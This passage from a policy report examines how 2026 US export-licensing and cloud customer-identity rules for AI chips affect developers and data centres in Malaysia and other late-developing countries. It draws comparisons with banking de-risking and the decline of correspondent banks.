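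The rule is more likely to steer a developer towards an American cloud company if its project is large. A cloud company in Kuala Lumpur with 500 unused H100s, for example, could rent 16 of them to a start-up immediately, because the new requirement covers moving chips, not renting out machines already in place. To train the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples within 90 days, a national laboratory would need about 2,050 H100s. With 500, the run would take about a year. The cloud company could order 1,550 more and wait for a licence, but an American competitor could order them without waiting.

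The gap will grow as chips age, because local companies will need licences for replacements as well as for expansion. They will also need a licence to buy used servers from another company in the same country, because the requirement covers domestic transfers. The AI Diffusion Rule's licence-free allowance for small orders appears to have ended with the rest of that rule.

Local data-centre owners might also have a reason to prefer American tenants. Morrison Foerster describes the exemption as covering American "ultimate consignees or end users". If BIS treats a tenant as the end user, a Malaysian company could import chips without a licence for a cluster reserved for an American customer, but would need one for the same cluster if it served Malaysian laboratories. Companies could ask BIS to clarify whether a tenant counts as the end user before comments close in January.

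A Malaysian developer can avoid the new requirement by renting chips in Japan or the United States. That may not suit a hospital or ministry that has to keep its data in Malaysia. These customers are more likely to use an American provider's local data centre.

### How long a licence takes

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 750.4 Procedures for processing license applications*, a licence application must be resolved or escalated within 90 days of the bureau registering it. Some delays, such as time spent waiting for the applicant to answer a question, don't count towards the 90 days.

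BIS reports that it took an average of 62 days to process licence applications in 2025, up from 60 in 2024. The average in fiscal year 2023 was 38 days. BIS describes its 2025 performance as expeditious and notes that a 43-day government shutdown slowed its work. But in CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey of chip exporters from early 2026, 56% reported average waits of more than 180 days and only 22% reported waits within the 90-day limit.

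The table shows how much 1,000 H100s could have earned during each wait, at the standard rental price implied by Downing's figures.

| Applications | Wait | Rental income from 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| All exports, fiscal year 2023 (average) | 38 days | $2.6 million |
| All exports, 2025 (average) | 62 days | $4.2 million |
| Chips to US allies, first half of 2025 (average) | 76 days | $5.1 million |
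| Exporters not mainly selling to China, early 2026 (median) | 135 days | $9.1 million |
| Exporters mainly selling to China, early 2026 (median) | 210 days | $14.1 million |

The buyer may recover some of this money by renting the chips out when they arrive, though they will be closer to obsolescence and customers may have gone elsewhere. If it has already built the data centre, it also has to pay for an empty building.

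The official average probably understates the wait for a Malaysian cloud company. It covers exports of every kind and counts only applications that BIS has finished processing, so long-pending applications do not raise it. The US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026) reports that some licence applications had been pending for one to two years, though the council's members mainly trade with China.

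Only 31 companies gave substantive answers to the CSIS survey, and the median of 135 days comes from seven of them. CSIS distributed the survey through industry associations that want faster licensing, and acknowledges that companies with bad experiences may have been more likely to reply. The 76-day figure, which the Semiconductor Industry Association collected from its members, is also a doubtful guide. According to a person familiar with BIS, cited in TTNews' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, chip exports to allies need a licence only if the chips could be used in missiles or the buyer is on a blacklist. Those cases might take longer than an ordinary sale to a cloud company.

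A wait of two to five months seems a reasonable guess for an applicant in one of the five countries, provided BIS neither prioritises nor delays these applications. For the laboratory in Kuala Lumpur, a 62-day wait would extend a 90-day project to about five months, and a 135-day wait would extend it to seven and a half months.

The new requirement also adds work for an agency that has lost staff. TTNews reports that BIS had 101 fewer employees than in 2024, a 19% drop, and that at least 15 licensing officers had left. Congress increased its budget by 23% for 2026, but most of the new money was for enforcement. Several people told TTNews that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every licence. The person familiar with BIS denied that closer control by senior officials had caused a backlog, and said that applications had fallen by 15% between 2024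 and 2025.

In April 2026 Representatives Gregory Meeks and Darrell Issa introduced a bill that would require BIS to decide on licences within 90 days and would order an audit of its reviews, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Issa Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Address Historic Backlog*. A firm deadline would help cloud companies plan, but officials under time pressure might refuse applications they had not finished checking.

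### Early effects in Malaysia

Malaysia has the most to lose of the five countries. It has attracted nearly $100 billion in data-centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Mustaffa reports in *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (2026) that data centres and cloud computing accounted for RM123.5 billion (S$38.9 billion), or 35.2%, of the investment the country approved in the first nine months of 2026.

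Data-centre approvals had already fallen in the third quarter of 2026, so the November rule cannot have caused that drop. Teoh puts data-centre investment in the first half of the year at RM95.8 billion, which leaves about RM28 billion for the third quarter, roughly two-fifths below the average for the first two quarters. A few large projects can change these totals a great deal, and the two figures may not cover exactly the same projects.

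YTL Power, whose parent group is one of Nvidia's cloud partners in Malaysia, lost an eighth of its market value, or RM5.5 billion, between 10 and 13 November. Investors worried about its exposure to Megaspeed after revelations that led Jensen Huang to resign as Nvidia's chief executive. The US government had not yet released the rule, but people in the industry expected new controls.

Bankers told Teoh the same week that about half of financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stalled, and that they expected delays of up to six months until Washington clarified its policy. One investment banker said that data-centre companies still had more demand than they could meet, but would have nothing to sell if the chips could not enter the country. The banker added that no lender would finance a company under US investigation.

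After the rule came out, a property consultant in Johor told Mustaffa that investors had become more selective but had not left. Projects that depended heavily on Chinese customers, or had no clear way to comply with US rules, could struggle to find funding. A Shanghai-based former project manager thought that up to half of the future capacity already under contract in Southeast Asia might never be built. Operators had reserved electricity for Chinese demand, sometimes because locking in the price was worth more to them than the penalty for not using the power.

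### What the host governments have said

On 10 November Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Ghani, said that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary was not under investigation because there was neither credible evidence nor a formal foreign request. Three days later his ministry said it had not cleared the company and was checking with customs whether anyone had re-exported imported chips. By 18 November the ministry was telling data centres to comply with the American rules.

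When the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies, the ministry had Malaysia's investment agency tell operators not to host them, lease them space or provide them with services. This instruction goes further than the Entity List, which does not generally bind a listed company's landlord. Mustaffa quotes the ministry as saying that Malaysia "will not allow itself to be used as a channel to circumvent export controls".

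Malaysian law gives the government few ways to check who rents compute. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to take American AI chips out of the country, but it does not require one to bring them in, and data centres need not disclose their customers. Nvidia has filled part of this gap through its contracts. Teoh reports that Nvidia requires its cloud partners to supply some know-your-customer information and to limit Chinese customers to 49% of their business. The US rule now requires deeper ownership checks, which Malaysia could make easier by setting up its own register of large compute customers.

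Singapore's government said in a statement on 16 November that it did not condone companies using their association with Singapore to get around other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). It was also discussing the details of the rule with US officials. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, warned that the measures could end the region's data-centre boom.

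### The position of Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil

Indosat, which rented Blackwell chips to a Chinese start-up in Jakarta, now needs a licence for new chips even if it plans to serve only Indonesians. Thai telecoms companies face the same requirement.

The rule can also affect public projects, such as the supercomputer in Brazil's 2024 national AI plan, which the government hopes will rank among the five most powerful in the world. A Brazilian public laboratory does not qualify for the exemption, so American chips for the machine would need a licence, even if an American company built it. A delay of a few months would matter less to a project that takes years than to a start-up, but a refusal could force the government to choose different chips or let an American company own the hardware.

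The rule could also shift the benefits of Redata toward American companies. Redata is a package of tax relief for data-centre equipment that Brazil's government introduced by provisional measure in September 2025. In return for the relief, operators generally had to offer at least 10% of their capacity to the domestic market. Brazilian and American companies could both save tax, but only the American companies can now import advanced chips without a licence. Brazilian developers might still get the capacity set aside for them, but American clouds could supply more of it.

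### Chinese customers and local developers

Most of the reported losses would come from a fall in Chinese demand. Teoh's article cites industry estimates that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. If those customers leave, data-centre owners will lose rent, banks may lose money on their loans, and Malaysia will lose jobs and tax revenue. These losses matter for a developing country, but they would not reduce Malaysian developers' access to compute.

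| Early effect | Main cause | Does it show a loss to local developers? |
|---|---|---|
| YTL Power's shares fall by an eighth | Exposure to Megaspeed | No |
| About half of financing deals stall | Uncertainty about US policy | Not yet, but less capacity might follow |
| Up to half of contracted future capacity may not be built | Loss of Chinese demand | Not directly |
| Local companies need licences for new chips | The five-country requirement | Possibly, through delay |

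Local developers could even gain in the short term. When a Chinese tenant leaves, a data centre that owns its chips can offer them to Malaysian customers, probably at a lower price. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 1% of the capacity that serves China could power about 5,000 of them, more than twice as many as the laboratory in Kuala Lumpur needs. But much of that capacity runs other equipment, and if the departing tenant owns the chips, selling them to a Malaysian company would require a licence.

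The longer-term effect could be the opposite. Chinese customers helped pay for buildings, power lines and networks that local developers can also use. If banks finance fewer data centres, Malaysian developers may have fewer providers to choose from, and those that remain are more likely to be American. Data centres that already serve a wide range of customers, or run social media and online shopping, should be less exposed.

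The evidence so far covers little more than two weeks. If BIS took 62 days, its 2025 average, it would decide an application filed on the rule's first day around 20 January 2027. Until then, estimates of delays are forecasts based on other kinds of exports, and nobody knows what share of applications BIS will refuse.

### Income and the choice of countries

Four of the five countries (Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil) are upper-middle-income, while Singapore is one of the richest in the world. This is weak evidence of a bias against developing countries. About three-fifths of the world's economies are low- or middle-income, so a random draw of five would include at least four such economies about a third of the time.

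Comparing the five countries with others that host large data centres is more informative, because BIS had no reason to consider places that import few chips. Many of those hosts are rich, which makes it more striking that four of the five listed countries are middle-income. But the four Southeast Asian countries on the list are also near China, and Chinese companies had turned to the region for chips they could not import. CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026) describes the new restrictions as an attempt to close that loophole. Singapore's inclusion suggests that wealth alone does not exempt a country from the rule. Showing a bias would require finding richer countries that BIS left off the list despite a similar risk of diversion.

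The United Arab Emirates is the nearest candidate. Warren says that BIS recently gave the Emirati company G42 access to advanced chips without a licence, despite reported concerns about diversion to China. BIS says its agreements with the Emirates and Saudi Arabia include strong security conditions. The contrast with Malaysia suggests that money and bargaining power help in negotiations with Washington, although different security commitments may explain some of the contrast.

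The exemption for American companies does not depend on the host country's income either. A Japanese cloud company needs a licence to send chips to its data centre in Johor, just as a Malaysian company does. But the Japanese company can still expand at home without a licence, while the Malaysian company needs one in Malaysia, where it has most of its customers.

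## Developers from late-developing countries that trained on rented compute

The five developers below, all from outside the main AI powers, trained language models on other organisations' chips and published enough detail to estimate the size of their runs. The largest run, for the United Arab Emirates' Falcon 180B, used about 4% of the 10^26 operations in President Biden's reporting threshold, and the others used less than 1%. High compute thresholds would not have covered any of these runs, but identity checks and limits on chip imports apply to much smaller customers and could have affected all five developers.

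### Five developers and their chips

The operations in the table are 6 × active parameters × tokens.

| Model | Country and income group | Chips and provider | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B (2023) | United Arab Emirates, high | Up to 4,096 A100s, Amazon | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10^24 | 3.8% |
| Sarvam 105B (2026) | India, lower-middle | At least 4,096 H100s in India, Yotta | 105 billion (about 10 billion active) | 12 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 | 0.7% |
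| Sarvam 30B (2026) | India, lower-middle | As above | 30 billion (2.4 billion active) | 16 trillion | 2.3 × 10^23 | 0.2% |
| Latam-GPT (2026) | Chile, high, with regional partners | 128 H200s, Amazon | 70 billion | 300 billion | 1.3 × 10^23 | 0.1% |
| SEA-LION v3 9B (2025) | Singapore, high | 64 H100s, Amazon | 9 billion | 200 billion | 1.1 × 10^22 | 0.01% |
| Sabiá-65B (2023) | Brazil, upper-middle | 512-core TPU cluster, Google | 65 billion | 10.4 billion | 4.1 × 10^21 | 0.004% |

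The published figures for the Amazon and Google runs identify the cloud company but not the data centre. The location matters for export licences but not for the 2024 proposal's identity checks, which depend on the provider's nationality.

Falcon 180B is the largest training run in the table, although it dates from 2023. In *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023), the Technology Innovation Institute, a government research body in Abu Dhabi, called it the largest openly documented pre-training run at the time. It used Nvidia's A100, the generation before the H100. At 40% utilisation, 4,096 A100s would take about 12 weeks to complete the run.

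Sarvam AI, an Indian start-up, used a domestic provider. *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* reports that the company trained both models entirely in India on compute from the government's IndiaAI Mission. NVIDIA's *Global Public Sector* names Yotta, an Indian cloud company, as the partner. India's Press Information Bureau values the government's financial and compute support for Sarvam at ₹246.72 crore, a little under $30 million. Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) lists about 10 billion active parameters for the larger model. With 4,096 H100s at 40% utilisation, both training runs together would take about a week, so Sarvam probably used much of its allocation for experiments and later stages of training.

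The other three developers saved compute through continued pre-training, in which a developer takes someone else's model with public weights and trains it further on new text, usually in local languages. IntelliNews' *Chile launches Latam-GPT in push for regional AI sovereignty* reports that Chile's national AI centre, CENIA, coordinated Latam-GPT with partners in more than 15 countries and built it on Meta's Llama 3.1. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, helped present the model in February 2026, according to Access Partnership's *Launch of the First Open Large Language Model for Latin America* (2026).

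The training time given for Latam-GPT looks too short. Omar Florez, who leads its pre-training, put the run at six days on 128 H200s and $360,000 in NTT DATA's *Latam GPT* (2026), a set of conference slides. Even at 100% utilisation, 128 H200s, which have the same peak speed as H100s, would complete only about half the run in six days in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilisation, they would need about 29 days. That also fits the budget better, at about $4 per chip-hour rather than the nearly $20 implied by six days. A six-day run would end before most of the official deadlines in the US proposals expired, but a month-long run might not.

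AI Singapore, a programme based at the National University of Singapore, adapted Llama and Google's Gemma. *SEA-LION* (Ng, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two models took about six and ten days to train on eight rented Amazon machines. Building on open multilingual models is common in the region. *OpenSeal* (2026) notes that two other well-known families of Southeast Asian models, Sailor 2 and SeaLLM 3, were also made this way.

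Maritaca AI, a Brazilian company, has rented Google's AI chips, called TPUs, for several generations of its Sabiá models. For the first, it trained Meta's original LLaMA further, using less than 1% of the compute Meta had used. *Sabiá-3 Technical Report* (2024) again describes further training of an existing model, on a later TPU. *Sabiá-4 Technical Report* (Laitz, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) describes training on two newer types of TPU but does not give the model's size or token count in that description. Sabiá-4 is very unlikely to have come near the threshold of 10^26 operations. Even a model with 400 billion parameters would need more than 40 trillion tokens to reach it, over twice as many as either Sarvam model used.

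Some developers work at a far smaller scale. Lelapa AI in South Africa trained InkubaLM from scratch on five African languages, according to *Lugha-Llama* (2025). The model has only 400 million parameters, so training it on even a trillion tokens would have taken about 2.4 × 10^21 operations, or 0.002% of the threshold.

### Which duties would have applied

None of the US customer-identity rules was in force when these developers trained their models. The table shows what would have happened if each rule or proposal had applied at the time.

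| Rule or design | Developers affected | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 proposal, identity checks | Those using Amazon or Google, if they contracted with a US company | Proof of identity, owners and payment |
| 2024 proposal, training reports | None under the interim test | None |
| Egan and Heim's scheme | None, though Falcon might have come close enough for a warning | A warning about the threshold |
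| SB 1047 | None | None |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Sarvam, through its provider | A licence or approved status for the provider's chips |
| November 2026 rule, customers from arms-embargoed countries | All five | Ownership checks, but no licence |
| November 2026 rule, five listed countries | Maritaca and AI Singapore, if they used a local provider | A possible wait while the provider obtained a licence for new chips |

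The identity checks proposed in 2024 would have been hard to apply to public institutions, such as a government institute in Abu Dhabi or a university programme in Singapore, because no one owns a quarter of them. Amazon would have had to decide which official or director had "substantial control", a term that BIS had not defined. Using free cloud credits would probably not have exempted Latam-GPT from the checks, because the proposal covers free trials.

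Falcon comes closest to a threshold under Egan and Heim's scheme, which counts a customer's total use. Its final run is 19% of their initial limit of 2 × 10^25 operations. They estimate that experiments could bring the institute's total to two to four times the final run, or 38% to 76% of the limit. The institute might therefore have received the warning they suggest at 50%, but it would not have had to pass the checks.

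Sarvam would have avoided the 2024 identity checks because it rented chips in India from Yotta, an Indian company. But the AI Diffusion Rule would have applied when the chips were imported. A cluster of 4,096 H100s is more than twice the annual allowance for small orders, so Yotta would have needed either approved status or a licence that used about 8% of India's quota. If approved as a national operator, Yotta would also have had to give BIS a list of its customers, including Sarvam, every six months.

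The House version of the Remote Access Security Act, which covers customers from any foreign country, could have the largest effect on the developers that use American clouds. BIS has not proposed applying its country rules for chip exports to rentals, but if it did, customers in the Emirates, Brazil and Singapore might need a licence to use advanced chips in Virginia.

### Obstacles the developers describe

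When these developers explain what limited their work, they cite money and data. Maritaca trained its first models on only 10.4 billion tokens because of the high cost, according to *Sabiá* (2023). Training the larger model cost about $80,000 at Google's list price. Interesante's *Can Latin America Build Its Own ChatGPT?* describes the $2 million in Amazon credits behind Latam-GPT as a stopgap. The project plans further training on a supercomputer at the University of Tarapacá in Chile, which will cost up to $5 million, according to Particle.news' *Chile Launches Latam-GPT, Open-Source AI Model Built for Latin America*.

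At the price Indosat paid for its Blackwell servers in Jakarta, $5 million would buy about 115 chips. That is well below the small-order allowance in the AI Diffusion Rule, and Chile is not among the five countries that BIS added to its licence requirement in November 2026. The university should therefore be able to buy its machine without waiting for a US licence.

Technical reports are poor evidence of whether cloud providers have refused or delayed developers from late-developing countries. A developer that a provider turned away may have no model to write about, and those that succeed seldom describe contract negotiations. The developers in the table may also have had unusually easy access. Amazon was a partner in Latam-GPT, and governments backed the Falcon, Sarvam and SEA-LION projects. Providers have less reason to doubt a government-backed project than an unknown start-up with a new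 bank account.

### Where a developer can rent training chips

Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024), in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, made the first map of AI chips in public clouds. In October 2023 they checked the websites and customer interfaces of Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent to see which Nvidia chips each cloud region offered. A region is a cluster of connected data centres that a customer can choose when renting. The six companies had 187 regions in 39 countries, but only 101 regions in 30 countries offered any of the AI chips in the study. The United States and China together had 49 of those 101 regions.

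Lehdonvirta and colleagues sort countries by the best chips available there:

| Group | Chips on offer | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Compute North | A100s or H100s, suited to training | 17, including the United States, China, India and Singapore |
| Compute South | V100s from 2017, better suited to running models | 13, including Brazil, Chile, Indonesia, Malaysia and South Africa |
| Compute Desert | None | All others, including the United Arab Emirates, Bangladesh and Kenya |

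By the World Bank's classification, India was the only lower-middle-income country with any of these chips in its cloud regions, and no low-income country had any. Only regions in the United States and the Netherlands offered the H100, the newest at the time.

The categories do not match income perfectly, since the Emirates and several other rich countries are in the Desert. Lehdonvirta and colleagues point out that rich countries can use diplomacy or build their own machines, while poor countries have few such options. In the Emirates, Falcon's developer rented from Amazon, and G42 negotiated with Washington for chips.

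The researchers also interviewed ten experts about why the best chips were so concentrated. US export controls explain China's lack of H100s, but not why Latin America had only V100s. One explanation is that early demand came from American developers, so cloud companies built their largest clusters near them. Later customers elsewhere could send training jobs to the United States with little loss of performance, which gave the companies less reason to build training clusters abroad. Distance matters more for running a finished model, because a faraway server can make an application such as a voice assistant noticeably slow.

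A developer in Nairobi can train a model without a local cluster, but needs continued permission to use a foreign one. The country that hosts the cluster can set rules for training there, such as requiring a data audit before a run begins, while countries without training chips have no such power over the models their citizens use.

The census has gaps that affect two of the five developers. It leaves out Google's TPUs, which Maritaca uses, and smaller cloud companies such as Yotta. It also records whether a region offers a type of chip but not how many, so a region with a few dozen A100s counts the same as one with thousands.

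The same researchers repeated the exercise with nine cloud companies, including three from Europe, in *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025). ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 132 of 225 cloud regions had AI chips. Those regions were spread over 33 countries, 24 of which had chips suitable for training. Brazil was the only South American country with AI chips in a public cloud region, and South Africa the only African one. The earlier census had counted V100s in Argentina, Chile and Peru, so cloud companies may have retired some old chips or the researchers may have stopped counting them.

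On these figures, a developer in any of about 170 countries would have to rent abroad to train on a major public cloud. Counting local providers and national supercomputers would lower that number somewhat. US companies operate 87 of the 132 regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*. Since only 22 of the regions are in China, Chinese companies must run at least 17 elsewhere. Customers that want to avoid US identity checks therefore have other options, but fewer of them.

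The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* estimates that the United States accounts for 87% of the world's cloud computing exports, so a rule for American providers would cover most cross-border renting. High-income countries bought 84% of US cloud exports in 2023, upper-middle-income countries 14% and lower-middle-income countries 2%. The share of low-income countries rounds to zero. These figures cover all cloud services, and AI training may follow a different pattern.

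Renting compute abroad can be a sensible choice. The World Bank warns that a local data centre needs cheap, reliable power and many local customers to cover its costs. *The geography of AI compute*, a summary of an OECD paper that adopts the census method, cautions against measuring success by domestic capacity, since a country may prefer to secure compute abroad. The OECD's current tracker, *AI compute*, distinguishes training from fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model using less data. It rates the V100 as suitable for fine-tuning, so countries in the Compute South can do some fine-tuning at home.

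### Do frontier rules keep latecomers behind?

Critics of the unequal distribution of compute often describe it as a form of dependence. *LLM Harms* (2025), a review of research on harms from language models, cites work from the Global South that calls it "digital colonialism", in which poorer countries supply training data to the north and then pay high prices to rent compute from it. The review also cites an estimate that Africa has less than 1% of the world's AI compute. Florez warned his audience in Lima that whoever owns the models will capture the gains in productivity while "the rest of the world rents it". Lehdonvirta compared countries that host compute with oil producers, which have gained outsized influence by controlling a critical resource.

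These complaints are mainly about who owns chips and models, and would remain even if the United States repealed all its controls. The more specific objection to frontier rules is that they can exempt small developers and still stop them from becoming large ones. The think tank CSIS and *The Diplomat* both raised versions of this objection in 2025 against the AI Diffusion Rule's country quotas.

The rule's drafters replied that it affected only frontier AI, and Egan and Heim made a similar case for their own threshold. The training runs in the table support both claims when measured by number of operations. Sarvam's largest run would need almost 140 times as many operations to reach 10^26, and Latam-GPT's would need almost 800 times as many.

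The reply is less convincing for rules that measure hardware. Sarvam's 4,096 H100s total about 65 million TPP, more than five times the November 2026 threshold for customers from arms-embargoed countries. Falcon's A100s total about 20 million. India and the Emirates are not under a US arms embargo, so neither developer would need a licence under that part of the rule. A laboratory in an embargoed country would need one to rent a similar cluster, even for a run of less than 1% of 10^26 operations.

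Most latecomers have far too little money to reach a compute threshold. A training run of 10^26 operations costs nearly $200 million at the standard H100 price. That is about seven times the Indian government's support for Sarvam and more than 300 times the roughly $550,000 that Particle.news reports as funding for the first version of Latam-GPT. An identity check that costs tens or hundreds of dollars adds very little to such sums. A delay or refusal matters more, because a developer with a fixed grant may be unable to pay for idle chips or a second attempt.

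### What small runs can achieve

Whether thresholds hold latecomers back also depends on their goals, since developers that want a model for their own languages and laws can achieve a lot with little compute. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026), a report on AI Singapore's latest models, describes training a 120-billion-parameter Nvidia model on another 33.5 billion tokens, then training it further for a day, starting with as many as 112 chips. On a set of regional tests scored out of 100, the model improved from 22 to 56 in Tamil and from 5 to 31 in Burmese. The two stages would cost about $24,000 at the standard H100 price.

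Sabiá-4 scored 97% on a multiple-choice test of Brazilian federal law, while the best rival model in the comparison scored 89%. Its developer, Maritaca, wrote the test and had trained the model on Brazilian legal texts, which makes the high score less surprising. On tasks that required software tools and web searches, Sabiá-4 scored 72% and the leading Google model scored 90%. Maritaca came close to the leading models, or passed them, in its speciality but did not match their general ability.

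Adaptation also carries over weaknesses from the original model. AI Singapore kept Nvidia's tokeniser, which splits Khmer, Lao and Tamil text into about five times as many tokens as the tokeniser in an earlier SEA-LION model, so the same compute covers much less text in those languages. Sarvam, which trained from scratch, designed its own tokeniser for India's 22 official languages. Further training can also make a model lose knowledge. Florez's slides show the score on a general knowledge test falling from 73% to 63% while the team was learning how to adapt Llama.

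Training from scratch would bring these developers closer to the thresholds, but not very close. Florez estimates that training a new 70-billion-parameter model on two trillion tokens would take 8.4 × 10^23 operations, nearly seven times as many as Latam-GPT's run. The Llama model he used as his example had already been trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which took about 6.6 × 10^24 operations. If a rule counted that earlier training, Latam-GPT would be at 6.7% of 10^26 operations instead of 0.1%.

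Latecomers' small runs therefore depend partly on large developers continuing to publish their weights. The AI Diffusion Rule did not control published weights, and none of the cloud rules described so far would stop a developer in Santiago from downloading Llama. If companies stopped releasing strong open models, or the US government restricted them, latecomers would have to train much larger models themselves or accept weaker ones.

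### If training runs keep growing

Lehdonvirta and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used for frontier models doubles about every six months. The table shows when three of the developers would reach 10^26 operations if the compute used for their largest runs grew at that rate or at half that rate.

| Starting point | Increase needed | Doubling every 6 months | Doubling every 12 months |
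|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B, 2023 | 26 times | 2026 | 2028 |
| Sarvam 105B, 2026 | 139 times | 2029 | 2033 |
| Latam-GPT, 2026 | 794 times | 2030 | 2035 |

Training compute has not grown steadily. The continued pre-training of each SEA-LION v4.8 model took about 2.5 × 10^21 operations, roughly a quarter of the amount for the 9-billion-parameter SEA-LION v3 model. The new models are larger, but they activate only 3 billion and 12 billion parameters for each token. AI Singapore improved its models while moving further from the threshold.

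Sarvam, by contrast, adapted its previous model from one by the French company Mistral, according to Artificial Analysis, and its 2026 models were the first large ones it trained from scratch. Sarvam says it will now train significantly larger models. Using the same 4,096 H100s at 40% utilisation for 90 days, it could complete a run of about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, which is 13% of the threshold in Biden's order and more than half of Egan and Heim's initial limit.

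A developer trying to catch up with the frontier would cross a fixed compute threshold well before it succeeded. Suppose Sarvam doubled the compute used in its largest run every three months while frontier companies doubled theirs every six. Even if the frontier in early 2026 had still been at Grok-3's 4.6 × 10^26 operations, Sarvam would pass the 10^26 threshold in less than two years but need nearly five to catch up. For about three years, it would be subject to rules written for frontier companies while still behind them.

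The effect on Sarvam in those years would depend on the rule. Under the 2024 proposal, an American provider would have to report Sarvam's training runs, but the runs could start at once. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, Sarvam would have to pass detailed checks to keep its access. The AI Diffusion Rule would not have affected Sarvam as long as it kept publishing its weights. But the rule would have limited the ability of a developer like Maritaca, which sells access to Sabiá-4, to train a closed model of that size in São Paulo or take its weights out of the United States.

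## Evidence from older screening regimes: bank checks and sanctions blocking

No government has applied a cloud identification rule long enough to show how providers treat customers who are hard to check. But banks have followed similar rules for decades, and many websites block visitors from countries under sanctions, so researchers have had time to measure the results. Banks cut off clients in poorer countries after US authorities raised the penalties for mistakes, but they also cut off clients in rich countries, and often had other reasons.

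### How de-risking works

De-risking means that a bank drops a whole group of customers instead of assessing each one. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, describes banks leaving clients they saw as high-risk or not worth the rising cost of compliance. A bank that reasons this way keeps a customer only if:

Profit from the customer > cost of checks + (probability of a fine × size of the fine)

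Closer checks make a fine less likely but cost the bank more. According to TXF's *Why are banks withdrawing from correspondent banking*, checking a small foreign bank costs as much as checking a large one, or even more. If a client brings in little profit, the cost of checks and expected fines may exceed that profit however closely the bank checks.

Most of the research concerns correspondent banking, in which one bank holds an account for another and makes payments abroad on its behalf. A bank in Fiji with no office in New York needs a correspondent to send and receive dollars. The correspondent knows the Fijian bank but not that bank's customers, yet US authorities can punish the correspondent for those customers' payments. An American cloud provider that sold through a foreign reseller would be in much the same position under the 2024 proposal.

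In June 2014 US authorities fined the French bank BNP Paribas $8.9 billion for violating sanctions against Sudan, Cuba and Iran. *Broken Relationships* (Borchert, De Haas and colleagues, 2023) notes that the bank had set aside only $1.1 billion and that the previous record was $1.9 billion. Other banks had to assume that their own mistakes could cost far more than they had thought.

### Lost links by region

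The Financial Stability Board (FSB, 2018), an international body of financial regulators, measures correspondent banking with data from SWIFT, the network that carries most cross-border payment messages. For each pair of countries, it counts the banks in one that receive messages from banks in the other. For example, if Fijian banks send messages to three American banks, Fiji has three active correspondents in the United States.

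Using a corrected method, the FSB found that the number of active correspondents fell by 4.1% in 2017. An earlier version of the method counted some links several times, which gave too much weight to the busiest routes and hid losses on quieter ones.

The latest public figures run to the end of 2022 and come from the Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures (CPMI, 2023), a group of central banks hosted by the Bank for International Settlements. *Cross-border payments* (Smets, 2025), a speech given by an official of that bank in October 2025, still used the 2011–22 data. The last column of the table gives the average number of foreign countries with which a country in the region had direct links.

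| Region | Change in active correspondents, 2011–22 | Change for dollar payments | Countries with direct links, December 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin America and the Caribbean | −47% | −50% | 13 |
| Oceania | −38% | −55% | 21 |
| Africa | −34% | −41% | 24 |
| Europe, except the east | −34% | −41% | 83 |
| Eastern Europe | −34% | −46% | 63 |
| Asia | −30% | −39% | 43 |
| North America | −19% | −19% | 82 |

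Africa lost the same share of its correspondent banks as most of Europe. West and Central Africa, which include some of the world's poorest countries, lost 21% to 23%, while northern Europe lost 36%. Small island economies had the heaviest losses. Melanesia, the Pacific region that includes Fiji and Papua New Guinea, lost 63% of its correspondents and 76% of those handling dollar payments.

A European country that loses a third of its links still has plenty of direct routes, but many African and Pacific countries had few to begin with.

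Even so, very few countries lost access completely. *On the global retreat of correspondent banks* (Rice and von Peter, 2020) used data on deposits between banks to work out which countries could still pay each other in 2018. At least 14% of country pairs had a direct link, and another 74% could route a payment through a third country. Eight destinations could not receive payments even through two intermediaries, and four Pacific islands could not send them. The total value of payments kept growing while the number of correspondents fell.

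### How much regulation had to do with it

Correspondent banks and the banks they stopped serving give different reasons for the end of these relationships. In a 2017 FSB survey cited by Rice and von Peter, about 40% of correspondent banks said they had ended relationships because their business strategy had changed. About a third said the relationships were no longer profitable, because of the checks required or for other economic reasons, and 22% cited compliance or reputation.

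Borchert and colleagues surveyed 91 banks that rely on correspondents, in 28 countries from Morocco to Mongolia. The most common explanation for losing a correspondent, chosen by 37%, was that the surveyed bank brought in too little business to justify the extra checks. Another 32% blamed stricter enforcement of anti-money-laundering rules, and only 3% blamed weaker demand from their customers. A bank that has lost its correspondent may prefer to blame foreign regulators, but the most common answer fits the de-risking calculation well.

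Some experts have doubted that regulation was the main cause. Marc Auboin of the World Trade Organization told TXF that there was only anecdotal evidence that know-your-customer rules were restricting banking in poorer areas. The timing partly supports the doubters, because the number of correspondents was already falling in every region in 2012 and 2013, before the BNP Paribas fine.

Rice and von Peter tested several explanations for the loss of correspondent banks by comparing countries from 2012 to 2018. Countries that the Financial Action Task Force repeatedly named as high-risk for money laundering lost about 20 percentage points more of their correspondents than others. Corrupt countries also lost more, and fast-growing ones lost fewer. A country's starting wealth made little difference to how quickly it lost them.

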